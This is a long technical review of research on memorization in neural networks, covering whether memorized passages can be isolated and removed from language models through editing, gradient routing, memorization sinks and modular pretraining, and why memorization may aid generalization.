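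Part of the contrast may come from how forgetting is measured. A model that has never seen a children's story can still predict much of it, so the loss on a forgotten story has less room to rise than the loss on a forgotten random string. This affects comparisons of how much the model forgot, but it doesn't explain why removing natural stories did more damage to the model's predictions of new stories.

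### Why training might reuse general features

Ghosal and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about a simplified network. Many sets of weights can fit the same training data, and under certain conditions gradient descent reaches the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum. A network can often fit a memorized passage with smaller weight changes if the changes are spread over features it already uses.

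Suppose that memorizing a passage requires raising one output by 2, and that each passage activates three general features, which other text also activates, and one private feature, which no other text activates. Suppose also that a natural story activates all four at strength 1, while a random string activates its private feature at strength 1 and each general feature at only 0.1.

| Passage and method | Change to each general weight | Change to the private weight | Sum of squared changes | Share of the effect from the private feature |
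|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural story, private feature only | 0 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| Natural story, smallest change | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| Random string, private feature only | 0 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| Random string, smallest change | 0.19 | 1.94 | 3.88 | 97% |

The smallest change puts three quarters of the memory of the natural story into features that other stories also depend on, but it leaves nearly all of the memory of the random string in the private feature, where an editor could delete it with almost no damage to anything else.

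The theorem makes the comparison for whole matrices. Let W\* be the smallest matrix that fits all the text except the memorized passage, and let Δ be the correction that the passage requires. Storing the correction in a private direction gives

$$\lVert W_{\text{separate}}\rVert^2=\lVert W^*\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

where the squared norm is the sum of all squared weights. If W\* uses r general directions, spreading the correction over them gives at most

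$$\lVert W_{\text{shared}}\rVert^2\le\lVert W^*\rVert^2+\frac{2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{r}$$

With ten general directions, the shared solution adds at most a fifth as much as the separate one, so training that ends at the smallest solution can't end at the separate one.

The proof covers a two-layer linear network trained on squared error from specially chosen starting weights. It also assumes that W\* has small weights, that the correction is large by comparison, and that some shared solution of this form fits the data. Real transformers meet few of these conditions. Even where they hold, the theorem rules out only complete separation. It doesn't determine how much of a memory ends up in shared directions, or how much harm removing the memory would do.

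This seems to conflict with a result from the previous section. Weight decay also favors small weights, yet in Merullo and colleagues' image classifier, more weight decay usually separated mislabeled images from ordinary ones more sharply. The two findings may be compatible, because a wrong label contradicts the general features, so reusing them would do little to help the model memorize it.

### Neurons that serve several memories

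*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) measured how well these removal methods work before Ghosal's group used them. Nobody knows in advance where a model stores a passage, so Chang and colleagues created cases where they knew the location. They took 156 definitions of things that became known in 2021, such as a new coronavirus variant, and taught each one to a separate copy of a model by changing only a random 0.1 percent of its MLP neurons. They then tested how well five localization methods could find those neurons. On Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights, the 0.5 percent of neurons ranked highest by the pruning method included 82.3 percent of the changed ones, compared with 0.5 percent for random guessing.

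The methods can therefore find a memory that really does sit in a few neurons. The second test used 505 passages that the model had memorized during its original training. For one passage at a time, Chang and colleagues switched off the 0.5 percent of neurons that a method rated most important. They then measured accuracy on that passage, on the other memorized passages and on ordinary text. These are the results for Pythia-6.9B:

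| Neurons switched off | Accuracy on the target passage | Accuracy on other memorized passages | Change in perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by pruning | −57.7 points | −14.7 points | +0.52 |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | −32.3 points | −4.9 points | +0.37 |
| Chosen at random | −0.2 points | −0.2 points | +0.02 |

Switching off the neurons for one memorized passage did the most damage to recall of related passages. In GPT2-XL, an older model, switching off the neurons for one postal address also impaired recall of other addresses, and the same happened among quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Removing a small share of neurons from many layers erased a passage more effectively than removing the same number from one layer.

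*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) cites these results as a sign that the functions of neurons are intertwined. But Chang and colleagues left open whether related passages share neurons or whether the methods are too crude to tell them apart. Later work gives some support to the second explanation. The pruning method has no penalty for choosing neurons the model needs for other text. Sakarvadia and colleagues' method, BalancedSubnet, has such a penalty, and it spared ordinary sequences in their small model.

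The table also shows that most of the collateral damage fell on other memorized passages, while perplexity on ordinary text rose by only about half a point. Memories that share neurons with one another could therefore still be separate, as a group, from general ability. This matters for the curvature edit, which removes low-curvature directions as a group and so doesn't have to delete one passage and keep the next. Contrary to the entanglement view, bulk recitation may be separable in this way even if no single passage can be removed cleanly.

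A related reply applies to Ghosal's experiment, which removed whole neurons. Removing a direction can be more selective, as in the earlier two-by-two example, so memories that look entangled when the weights are divided by neuron may be separable when they are divided another way. This reply works less well against the theorem, which already concerns directions. The rise in perplexity after the curvature edit is also consistent with some shared machinery. A direct test would apply the curvature edit to models trained on Ghosal's repeated stories and random strings.

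### Reciting with a model that never saw the text

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, compared models that differed only in whether they had seen certain passages. They took partly trained Pythia models and trained two copies of each further on the same data, adding new passages at regular intervals for one copy and keeping the other as a control.

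Models that were further along in training memorized longer stretches of the new passages from the same number of exposures. Shuffling the words usually made a passage harder to memorize. Both results suggest that a model uses its knowledge of language when it memorizes, though predictable text may simply leave less to store. The control model, which had not seen the memorized passages, still predicted about a quarter of their tokens correctly. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) used the Pythia models' attention patterns to classify memorized passages, and also concludes that models guess a significant share of the passages they appear to have memorized. No edit could remove such guesses without affecting the model's command of language.

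Huang and colleagues tested which tokens depend on the opening of a passage by replacing the internal signals at single positions in the prompt with signals from random text. Only some of the memorized tokens changed. A closing parenthesis, for instance, might depend only on the opening one. Huang and colleagues propose that the model stores information about some of the tokens and fills in the rest by ordinary prediction.

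Their most direct test of shared machinery transplants signals between the two copies. The researchers give both models the opening of a memorized passage and copy signals from the trained model into the control at one layer. They then check whether the control produces the next memorized token. For an MLP layer, they compare three conditions:

1. The control receives the signals that bypass the MLP, but its own MLP works from its own input.
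2. The control also receives the trained model's input to the MLP and processes it with its own weights.
3. The control also receives the trained model's output from the MLP.

Suppose these conditions produce the memorized token 5, 17 and 25 percent of the time. The control's MLP then reproduces (17 − 5) ÷ (25 − 5) = 60 percent of the effect, even though its weights were never trained on the passage. In the real experiment, on a model with 160 million weights, the figure was above 50 percent for most attention and MLP layers. It was about 30 percent for a few lower layers, which Huang and colleagues think probably store memorized information.

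The experiment shows that much of the machinery for recitation is general. It is weaker evidence about storage, because the control receives signals from a model that has memorized the passage, and those signals may already carry the stored information. The transplants also reproduced only one or two tokens at a time, and their success rate was close to zero by the fourth token.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether other prompts can still recover a passage after existing removal methods are applied. They used GPT-Neo 125M, a small model in which *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) had traced memorized paragraphs partly to an attention head. After two of the methods, the original prompts still recovered the full 50-token continuation for 22 percent of passages. When they tried about 1,000 altered prompts per passage, with shifted boundaries or similar words substituted,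 the share rose to 56 percent. A third method, which prunes neurons, prevented recovery better but often made the model repeat itself.

### Editing a fact where it does not seem to be stored

Research on factual knowledge raises a different problem, since a successful edit may be weak evidence of where the content was stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the probability of the correct answer falls. The method then restores the original signals at a few layers and measures how much of that probability returns.

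Next, they edited one layer at a time with ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by changing a single MLP matrix, and recorded how well the false replacement took hold. Causal tracing barely helped predict which edits would succeed, though edits should have worked best at the layers it identified if facts had to be edited where they are stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 percent. The same layers were better for editing nearly every fact. Erasing a fact gave a similar result. Across all the editing methods and goals that Hase and colleagues tried, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 percent of the variation.

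The proposed explanation is that information builds up from layer to layer, so a strong edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This weakens any argument that a group of weights must contain a memory because changing those weights alters the model's answer. It also weakens the argument that an edit must fail because no single location for the memory has been found.

Chang and colleagues designed their test with this result in mind. They only switched neurons off, because an edit that can rewrite weights freely might succeed almost anywhere. The curvature edit is closer to switching neurons off than to rewriting weights, since it adds nothing new. Even so, singular-value truncation did about as well in a different layer, which fits Hase and colleagues' explanation.

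### Memorizing as a skill

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that storing one set of sequences makes the next set easier to store. This should not happen if each memory is simply an isolated entry. They trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. Because the bits were random, a model could not use knowledge of language to predict them.

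After 40,000 training steps, the researchers replaced the whole set with new random sequences. Accuracy fell immediately to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, could memorize some of the new sequences after seeing them once. Even before the switch, rarer sequences, which the models tended to learn later, needed fewer presentations. In 12-layer models, the number of presentations needed was roughly proportional to the frequency rank to the power −0.7. By this rule, the 1,000th most frequent sequence needs less than a hundredth as many presentations as the most frequent one.

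Nguyen and colleagues call this effect meta-memorization. It is evidence that storing text involves a general skill, so an edit that damaged this skill would affect much more than the memories it targeted. But their account of the mechanism also partly supports separation. In one-layer models, the attention layer learned a reusable way of summarizing any sequence, while the MLP stored the particular sequences. The fully trained model had forgotten the first set, but a model that combined its attention weights with the MLP weights from before the switch recalled some of it.

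After the switch, the models lost the first set of sequences but kept their improved ability to memorize, which shows that content and skill can be separated. However, random bits are closer to Ghosal's random strings than to natural passages, since they give a model no general features to reuse. Nguyen and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with sequences that have a controlled amount of structure. This would test whether the division between attention and MLP layers holds when memorized text and general patterns overlap.

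## The view that separation has to be built in during training

If ordinary training stores a passage of natural text in features that the model also uses for other text, as Ghosal's theorem suggests, then it may not be possible to remove the passage from the finished model without affecting that other text. Some researchers therefore argue that developers have to reserve weights for memorized content before training begins, and control which examples can use or change them. Developers can then delete the reserved weights after training without searching for the content.

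### Neurons tied to single examples

After finding no memorizing layer in their image classifiers, Maini and colleagues designed a training method to confine memorization to particular neurons. The method, example-tied dropout, adapts ordinary dropout, a common technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. In example-tied dropout, the selection is fixed. Some neurons in each layer, the generalization neurons, are always active. Each training example also has its own small set of memorization neurons, which are active only when the network trains on that example. For testing, the researchers switch off all the memorization neurons.

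They tried this on CIFAR-10 and on two collections of digits, SVHN (house numbers) and MNIST (handwriting), with wrong labels on 10 percent of the training images. The table shows results before and after they switched off the memorization neurons:

| Collection | Wrong labels reproduced | Correct labels reproduced | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
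| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

The 3.1 percent for CIFAR-10 is close to what a network with no memory of the wrong labels would produce. Such a network would misclassify about 17 percent of the images. If it spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would pick the planted label about 2 percent of the time by chance. Networks with ordinary dropout, or with only 40 percent of their weights, still reproduced more than 99 percent of the wrong labels. The benefit therefore came from tying neurons to examples, not just from using fewer neurons at a time.

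The CIFAR-10 network also lost 9 percent of the correctly labeled training images. Most of these were ambiguous, unusual, or already mislabeled in the original dataset, so the network had probably memorized them too. Increasing the share of generalization neurons from 10 to 60 percent reduced this loss, but left 4.9 percent of the wrong labels in place instead of 2.9 percent.

### Controlling which weights a text can change

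Another approach controls which weights each piece of training data can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by multiplying gradients by a mask m that depends on the data. In its simplest form, the training step becomes:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m × gradient

A weight changes as in ordinary training if its mask m is 1 and stays the same if m is 0. When the model trains on text that a developer may later want to remove, m is 0 for the ordinary weights and 1 for the reserved ones.

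Cloud and colleagues found that routing coped better with missing labels than data filtering, which means leaving the unwanted text out of the training set. This matters because labels are rarely complete, and routing would otherwise seem to offer little advantage over filtering. They trained a small transformer on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees. When only some of those stories had labels, deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did. However, the deletion also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more text.

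Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Training on the labeled stories creates forest features in the reserved neurons. These features help the model predict the unlabeled forest stories, which leaves less error for the other neurons to learn from. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single internal dimension, and the model also learned to use that dimension for Oregon, Colorado and Texas.

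In their largest experiment, on a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to reserved neurons. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text from a biosecurity benchmark but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model had depended on them for much more than virology. It recovered most of its general ability after 32 steps of further training on web text. The researchers then retrained it on two of the biosecurity documents, which left the loss on such text 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text, so the removal was selective in the end.

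Ghosal and colleagues found the same dependence when they applied gradient masking to memorized passages. They divided the neurons in each MLP layer of their children's-story model into a memorization group and a general group. Training on the repeated stories updated only the memorization neurons, and training on the other stories updated only the general ones.

The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and ended with a clearly higher loss on new stories, even with all its neurons switched on. A repeated story still contains ordinary grammar and vocabulary, but the general neurons could not learn from it.

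Switching off the memorization neurons then made the model's predictions of new stories even worse, and the damage grew as training continued. Ghosal and colleagues call the cause co-adaptation. The mask limits which weights a story can change, but the memorization neurons still contribute to every prediction. For example, if the correct output for an ordinary sentence is 10 and a memorization neuron adds 2, the general neurons learn to supply 8. Removing the memorization neuron leaves an output of 8, whereas a model that had never seen the memorized passage would have learned to supply all 10.

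Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified linear network that sees the memorized passage once. After N further training steps on other text, the outputs of the edited network differ from those of a network that never saw the passage by at least

$$N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2\lVert x\rVert$$

where γ is the learning rate, c is the smallest similarity between any two passages, and ‖x‖ is the size of the input. They conclude that co-adaptation increases with training, but this minimum grows only for about the first 1/γ steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, the part of the formula that depends on N rises to 0.37 after 100 steps and falls to 0.0004 after 1,000. The theorem therefore shows that co-adaptation can occur, while the evidence that it keeps growing comes from the experiment.

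### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues' alternative, memorization sinks, applies the idea of example-tied dropout to text. In their 344-million-weight model, 70 percent of the neurons in each MLP layer are shared and always active, and the other 30 percent form a pool of sink neurons. Each passage has an identifier that seeds a random number generator, which selects 30 percent of the pool, so a repeated passage activates the same sinks each time. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, of which about 1,230 are sinks, and about 370 of those are active for any one passage. Different passages use overlapping sets of sinks because there are far more passages than neurons.

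Training on the passage updates all the active neurons, including the shared ones, so the model can still learn general knowledge from repeated text. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the way models forget mostly keeps the shared neurons from memorizing the passage too.

In ordinary training, a model partly learns a passage, and updates from other text then overwrite some of what it learned. When the passage reappears, its loss is high again, so training makes another large change to weights throughout the network. As this cycle repeats, the memory spreads across many weights.

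Sinks break the cycle because most other passages don't activate them. Suppose that each appearance of a passage strengthens the memory of it by 1, both in the shared neurons and in its sinks, and that each other passage weakens the memory by 0.02 in any neurons it activates. If the passage appears once every 40 steps, the net gain per cycle is:

- shared neurons: 1 − 39 × 0.02 = 0.22
- sinks, active for 30 percent of other passages: 1 − 0.3 × 39 × 0.02 = 0.77

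In a real model, the difference can grow further. Once the sinks have stored the passage, the model predicts it well when it appears again, so the gradient is small. That gradient does little to reinforce the passage in the shared neurons, while training on other text continues to erode what they had stored. General features don't erode this way because many different passages strengthen them.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this explanation by tracking the loss on one story that appeared every 40 steps. Under ordinary training, the loss still swung widely late in training, while with sinks it swung less and stayed lower. In their main small-scale experiment, they measured the loss on repeated stories with the sinks switched off. That loss began to rise late in training, as it should if the shared neurons were losing earlier memories.

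At the end of that experiment, removing the sinks raised the loss on repeated stories from almost zero to about two thirds of the level for a model that had not memorized them. The loss on new stories was about the same as after ordinary training and lower than for a model trained without the repeated stories, so the shared neurons had learned something general from them. Memorization sinks also gave a better balance between forgetting and damage than pruning or integrated gradients did on the ordinary model.

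The researchers then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on web text that included 5,000 repeated children's stories. After ordinary training, the loss was about 200 times lower on the repeated stories than on new ones. With memorization sinks, removing the pool closed more than half of this gap, and the loss on new stories stayed about the same as after ordinary training.

Closing half the gap still leaves a good deal of memorization. If the loss were 2 on new stories and 0.01 on repeated ones, closing half the gap would raise the loss on repeated stories to about 1. The typical probability of the correct next token would fall from 99 to 37 percent, still well above the 14 percent for a new story. Ghosal and colleagues measured loss instead of recitation, and left for later research the question of whether carefully chosen prompts could still extract the stories. Because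 the models and measurements differ, we can't tell from these results whether sinks offer a better trade-off than Merullo's curvature edit.

The method also depends on consistent identifiers. It still worked when 10 percent of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but at 50 percent it isolated the memorized stories much less well. For the larger models, Ghosal and colleagues calculated the identifier from the exact tokens of each document, so two copies of a news article that differed by one word would usually activate different sinks. A developer would have to group such near-copies before training.

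### Reserving weights for a whole subject

Later methods apply similar ideas to whole subjects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced selective gradient masking, or SGTM, which reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons for a subject that a developer may want to remove. It combines a mask on the gradients with a mask on the model's active weights:

| Training text | Weights active during prediction | Weights that change |
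|---|---|---|
| Labeled for removal | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labeled for keeping | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The mask on text labeled for keeping is meant to counter co-adaptation by regularly making the model predict without the reserved weights. SGTM also differs from Cloud's original method in that it calculates all the gradients normally, then discards the ones for weights that should not change. The original method stops the error signal at chosen neurons on its way back through the network, which also alters the gradients of earlier layers.

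Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's automatic topic classifier identified the biology articles, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry, or earth and environmental science (strict filtering).

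The results are reported as a compute penalty, the share of its training computation that an ordinary model could have skipped and still matched the edited model's loss. A penalty of 38 percent means the edited model predicts a subject only as well as an ordinary model would after 62 percent of its training. A good method should produce a high penalty on biology and a low one elsewhere.

| Method | Biology | Related fields | General knowledge |
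|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filtering | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filtering | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative values arise because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on more general text. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept more of the related fields than strict filtering did. Its advantage over weak filtering is less clear, because it removed only slightly more biology but much more of medicine and the other related fields. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM still offers the better trade-off, since its loss on biology was higher than either filtered model's at any given level of performance on the other subjects.

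They also measured how much further training the models needed to relearn biology. A model edited with RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal signals for unwanted text, returned to the ordinary model's loss after 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model took 350 steps, the same as strict filtering, while weak filtering took 325. Those 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of the roughly 137 million in the original training set.

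SGTM's higher loss on general knowledge could explain some of this resistance, since a weaker model might learn more slowly. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with partly trained filtered models whose general loss matched SGTM's. SGTM took about as long to recover as the matched model with weak filtering, but its loss fell faster at first. They suggest SGTM had lost some of its biology knowledge only superficially.

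One result complicates the claim that SGTM stores biology separately and then removes it. The compute penalty on biology was already 85 percent before the researchers deleted the reserved weights. Those weights were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each block, and the model never learned the subject well. In this form, SGTM resembles data filtering more than the removal of stored knowledge. A looser version, with more reserved neurons and fewer restrictions on the other weights, had a penalty of 30 percent before deletion and 88 percent afterward. This is better evidence that a model can learn a subject and then lose most of it, though the removal was less complete.

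### Missing labels and larger models

All these methods require labels or identifiers for the training data, which developers of large models often lack. The evidence on incomplete labels is fairly encouraging. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish children's stories and tried to remove the Spanish. When they left 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabeled, the model saw 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent as many. This leakage was smaller in larger models, across sizes from 8 million to 64 million weights.

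They also found direct signs of absorption. Unlabeled Spanish text produced proportionally larger gradients in the reserved weights than in the others. But the evidence on this mechanism is mixed. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a related method to remove unwanted behaviors from models with up to 32 billion weights, but they did not find such a strong separation of gradients in their small-scale tests.

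Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on bodies of knowledge in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added small removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp to models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. In their main experiment on these subjects, text on a module's subject always updated that module and also updated the shared weights half the time. This let the shared weights learn from specialized text, which strict gradient masking prevents. The method also switched on a random module for some general text, so that the shared weights learned to work with or without that module.

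At every size, removing the modules gave results close to those of data filtering. Both methods suppressed the unwanted subjects more strongly as the models grew, although Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion weights and above. Model size is therefore a weaker objection to removing subjects than to removing memorized passages, for which Ghosal's largest model had 1.7 billion weights and was trained on only 2 billion tokens. The modules had a clear advantage over filtering when half of the training data was unlabeled. With its modules removed, the model predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for filtering.

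Roland and colleagues' results also raise doubts about whether the separation has to be there from the start of training. They tried training a model on general text alone, then freezing it and adding a small set of trainable weights for each subject. With complete labels, this worked about as well as their modules. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge that a model has already learned into removable experts. The method applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. During further training, hazardous text can change only the removable experts, of which there are few, and the router that chooses between experts. Ordinary text trains the original experts to work without the removable ones, which should make the hazardous knowledge in the original experts fade.

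### Subjects and memorized passages

Removing a subject is different from removing memorized text. Memorization sinks are meant to let developers remove a passage's exact wording while the shared neurons keep anything general learned from it. SGTM is meant to keep everything learned from text labeled for removal out of the shared weights, so if the text explains how cells divide, the explanation should be removed along with the wording. Its success with biology is therefore evidence that developers can confine knowledge to reserved weights, but only weak evidence that they can separate memorized wording from understanding.

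Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a variant that closely resembles memorization sinks. The variant kept more general and related knowledge but had a worse overall trade-off than SGTM or either filter, which is unsurprising because the variant let biology articles change many of the shared weights. The comparison doesn't show that SGTM would be better at removing repeated passages.

Subjects also overlap, which limits how cleanly any method can remove one. Medicine depends on biology, so even weak filtering, which left every medical article in the training set, had a compute penalty of 7 percent on related fields. Overlap can make a subject hard to remove, too. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments with children's stories, a filtered model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model would after 65 percent of its training.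 Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it, and claim only that gradient routing could reduce that harm. Roland and colleagues mention later work by Ghosal's group that uses similar methods to isolate many individual facts, which are narrower than whole subjects.

None of these experiments on memorized passages or subjects measured reasoning directly. Ghosal's, Shilov's and Roland's groups all used average loss on text to judge what the models kept, and average loss, like perplexity, can hide damage to a narrow skill. The unchanged loss on children's stories in Ghosal's experiments is good evidence that the models kept their command of simple language, but it doesn't show whether they could still solve a word problem or follow a chain of rules.

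## The view that good generalization needs memorized detail

If a model needs memorized content to handle new cases, removing that content would make the model worse even if the removal damaged nothing else. Feldman's theory gives the strongest argument that models do need it. The theory concerns leave-one-out memorization, in which a network gives an example's recorded label only because that example was in its training set.

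### Why an accurate learner memorizes rare cases

The argument runs as follows:

1. Each class contains many subgroups, most of them rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles and against many backgrounds. A training set will contain exactly one example of many of these subgroups.
2. A learner often cannot predict accurately on a subgroup until it has seen an example of it.
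3. Memorizing a lone example is useful if its subgroup makes up about 1 in n of all cases, where n is the size of the training set. It is useless if the example is an oddity that will almost never recur.
4. With only one example, the learner cannot tell whether its subgroup will recur.
5. The rare subgroups that do recur add up to a substantial share of new cases, so a learner that ignores them all will make many more mistakes.

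The most accurate learner therefore memorizes the oddities along with the useful examples. It also memorizes some wrong labels, because the recorded label of an unusual example is still the one most likely to be correct. But if a mislabeled example has many correctly labeled neighbors, the learner can infer the true label, and memorizing the wrong one can be harmful.

Consider an invented collection of photographs from which a learner receives 1,000 training examples. Common subgroups make up 70 percent of the collection, and the rest divides as follows:

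| Subgroups | Number | Share of all photographs, each | Expected number seen exactly once | Accuracy at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 74 | 7.4 points |
| Oddities | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01 points |

If one example is enough to recognize a subgroup, and the learner always fails on that subgroup without it, memorizing all 174 lone examples raises accuracy by 7.4 points. More than half of these examples add almost nothing to accuracy, but the learner cannot distinguish them from the useful ones.

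Feldman proves a general version of this for a simplified setting:

$$\text{error}\ge\text{lowest possible error}+\tau\times(\text{lone examples not fitted}),\qquad \tau=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here α is a subgroup's share of all cases, and τ is the expected share of a subgroup that has been seen once. In the invented collection, τ is about 0.0004. Feldman also works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup, and a learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible rate of 15 percent.

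Arpit and colleagues made networks worse at fitting random labels with little effect on their accuracy with true labels, which seems to contradict this view. Feldman replies that nearly all these networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, but scored at most 78 percent on new images. So they must still have memorized many of the true labels.

### Testing the theory on photographs

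Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70 percent of a dataset, so that they could compare classifiers that had seen a given image with those that had not. On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Leaving these images out of training lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while leaving out the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, partly because the random images included many memorized ones.

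In a more specific test, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of images in which memorizing a training image helped a model classify a particular new image. On CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which seeing the training image raised the chance of classifying the new one correctly by at least 15 percentage points. When they retrained without the training images from these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Accuracy on the 888 new images in the pairs fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

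This is what the theory predicts, since each memory helps with a few similar cases. It also suggests that losing the memories would do little damage elsewhere. Some of the benefit comes from flaws in the collections, because the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80 percent of the effects were weaker, and most of those pairs were similar-looking photographs from different sets.

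Feldman and Zhang also trained one classifier on all of CIFAR-100, froze all but its last layer, and retrained that layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen layers already represented the memorized images much like others of the same class, so most of the memorization must have happened before the last layer.

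### When irrelevant details have to stay

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks an accurate model must memorize more than labels. It must retain almost everything about training examples that are the only ones of their kind, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one task, a learner has to recognize which group a string of bits belongs to. Suppose each string has 100 bits, of which 20 are shared by every member of the group and 80 are random. After seeing one member, the learner cannot tell which bits are shared. A new member will match the stored string in about 60 places, while an unrelated string will match in about 50, give or take 5. If the learner stores only half of the bits, the expected matches fall to 30 and 25, give or take 3.5. The gap shrinks from 2 times the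 typical variation to 1.4 times, so the learner makes more mistakes. With many members to compare, it could identify the 20 shared bits and discard the rest.

Another task is a simple version of next-token prediction. Each group has its own reference string, and the learner sees the beginning of one, cut off at a random point. It must later predict the next bit after a different cut. For a single group without noise, the information that the model retains about its training example is at least

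$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\bigl(1-h(2\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

bits, where d is the length of the reference string, ε is the model's error above the lowest possible, and h is the binary entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first factor is the average length of an example. If ε is 1 percent, h(0.02) is 0.14, so the model must retain about 86 percent of the average example.

These theorems apply to any procedure that turns training data into a model, including training followed by an edit, so no edit could erase these details and leave the model close to the best possible accuracy. In an experiment with artificial data for the group-recognition task, Brown and colleagues recovered over 97 percent of the bits of lone examples just by querying trained classifiers.

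A learner no longer needs to memorize irrelevant detail when it has enough examples of every group. Brown and colleagues also assume that groups are independent, which is a considerable simplification for language, where knowledge of one subject often helps with another. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far such theoretical results carry over to typical datasets.

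Memorized details can also supply the inputs to a rule, so a network that can add may still get a sum wrong if it has not memorized a symbol's value. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up the values of three pictured symbols. Most symbols were handwritten digits, but the training set also included characters from the handwritten alphabets in the Omniglot collection, with each character appearing only once. Networks that processed each picture separately and then combined the results could add two of these characters in pairings they had never seen. They did much worse when strong weight decay kept them from memorizing the training data.

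### One network with a rule and exceptions

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study a network trained on a mix of rule-based and random labels. Each input is a long list of random numbers. For most training examples, the label is +1 or −1, given by the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers, with the weights hidden from the network. For a share ε of the examples, called "facts", the label is random, and nothing marks these examples as different from the rest. The network has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall every fact.

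A network that only weights and adds its inputs cannot do both well, because the weights that match the rule get half of the facts wrong. Networks with many more features can. Farné and colleagues analyze them through kernel regression, which predicts a label from an input's similarity to each training input. In their simplest version, the similarity function is

$$K(\rho)=a\rho+b\rho^2$$

where ρ is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. At a ρ of 0.01, the squared term is only a hundredth as large as the linear one if a and b are equal. At a ρ of 1, they are the same size. The squared term therefore has almost no influence on a new input but a large influence on a stored one. The linear term learns the rule, and the squared term provides room for exceptions.

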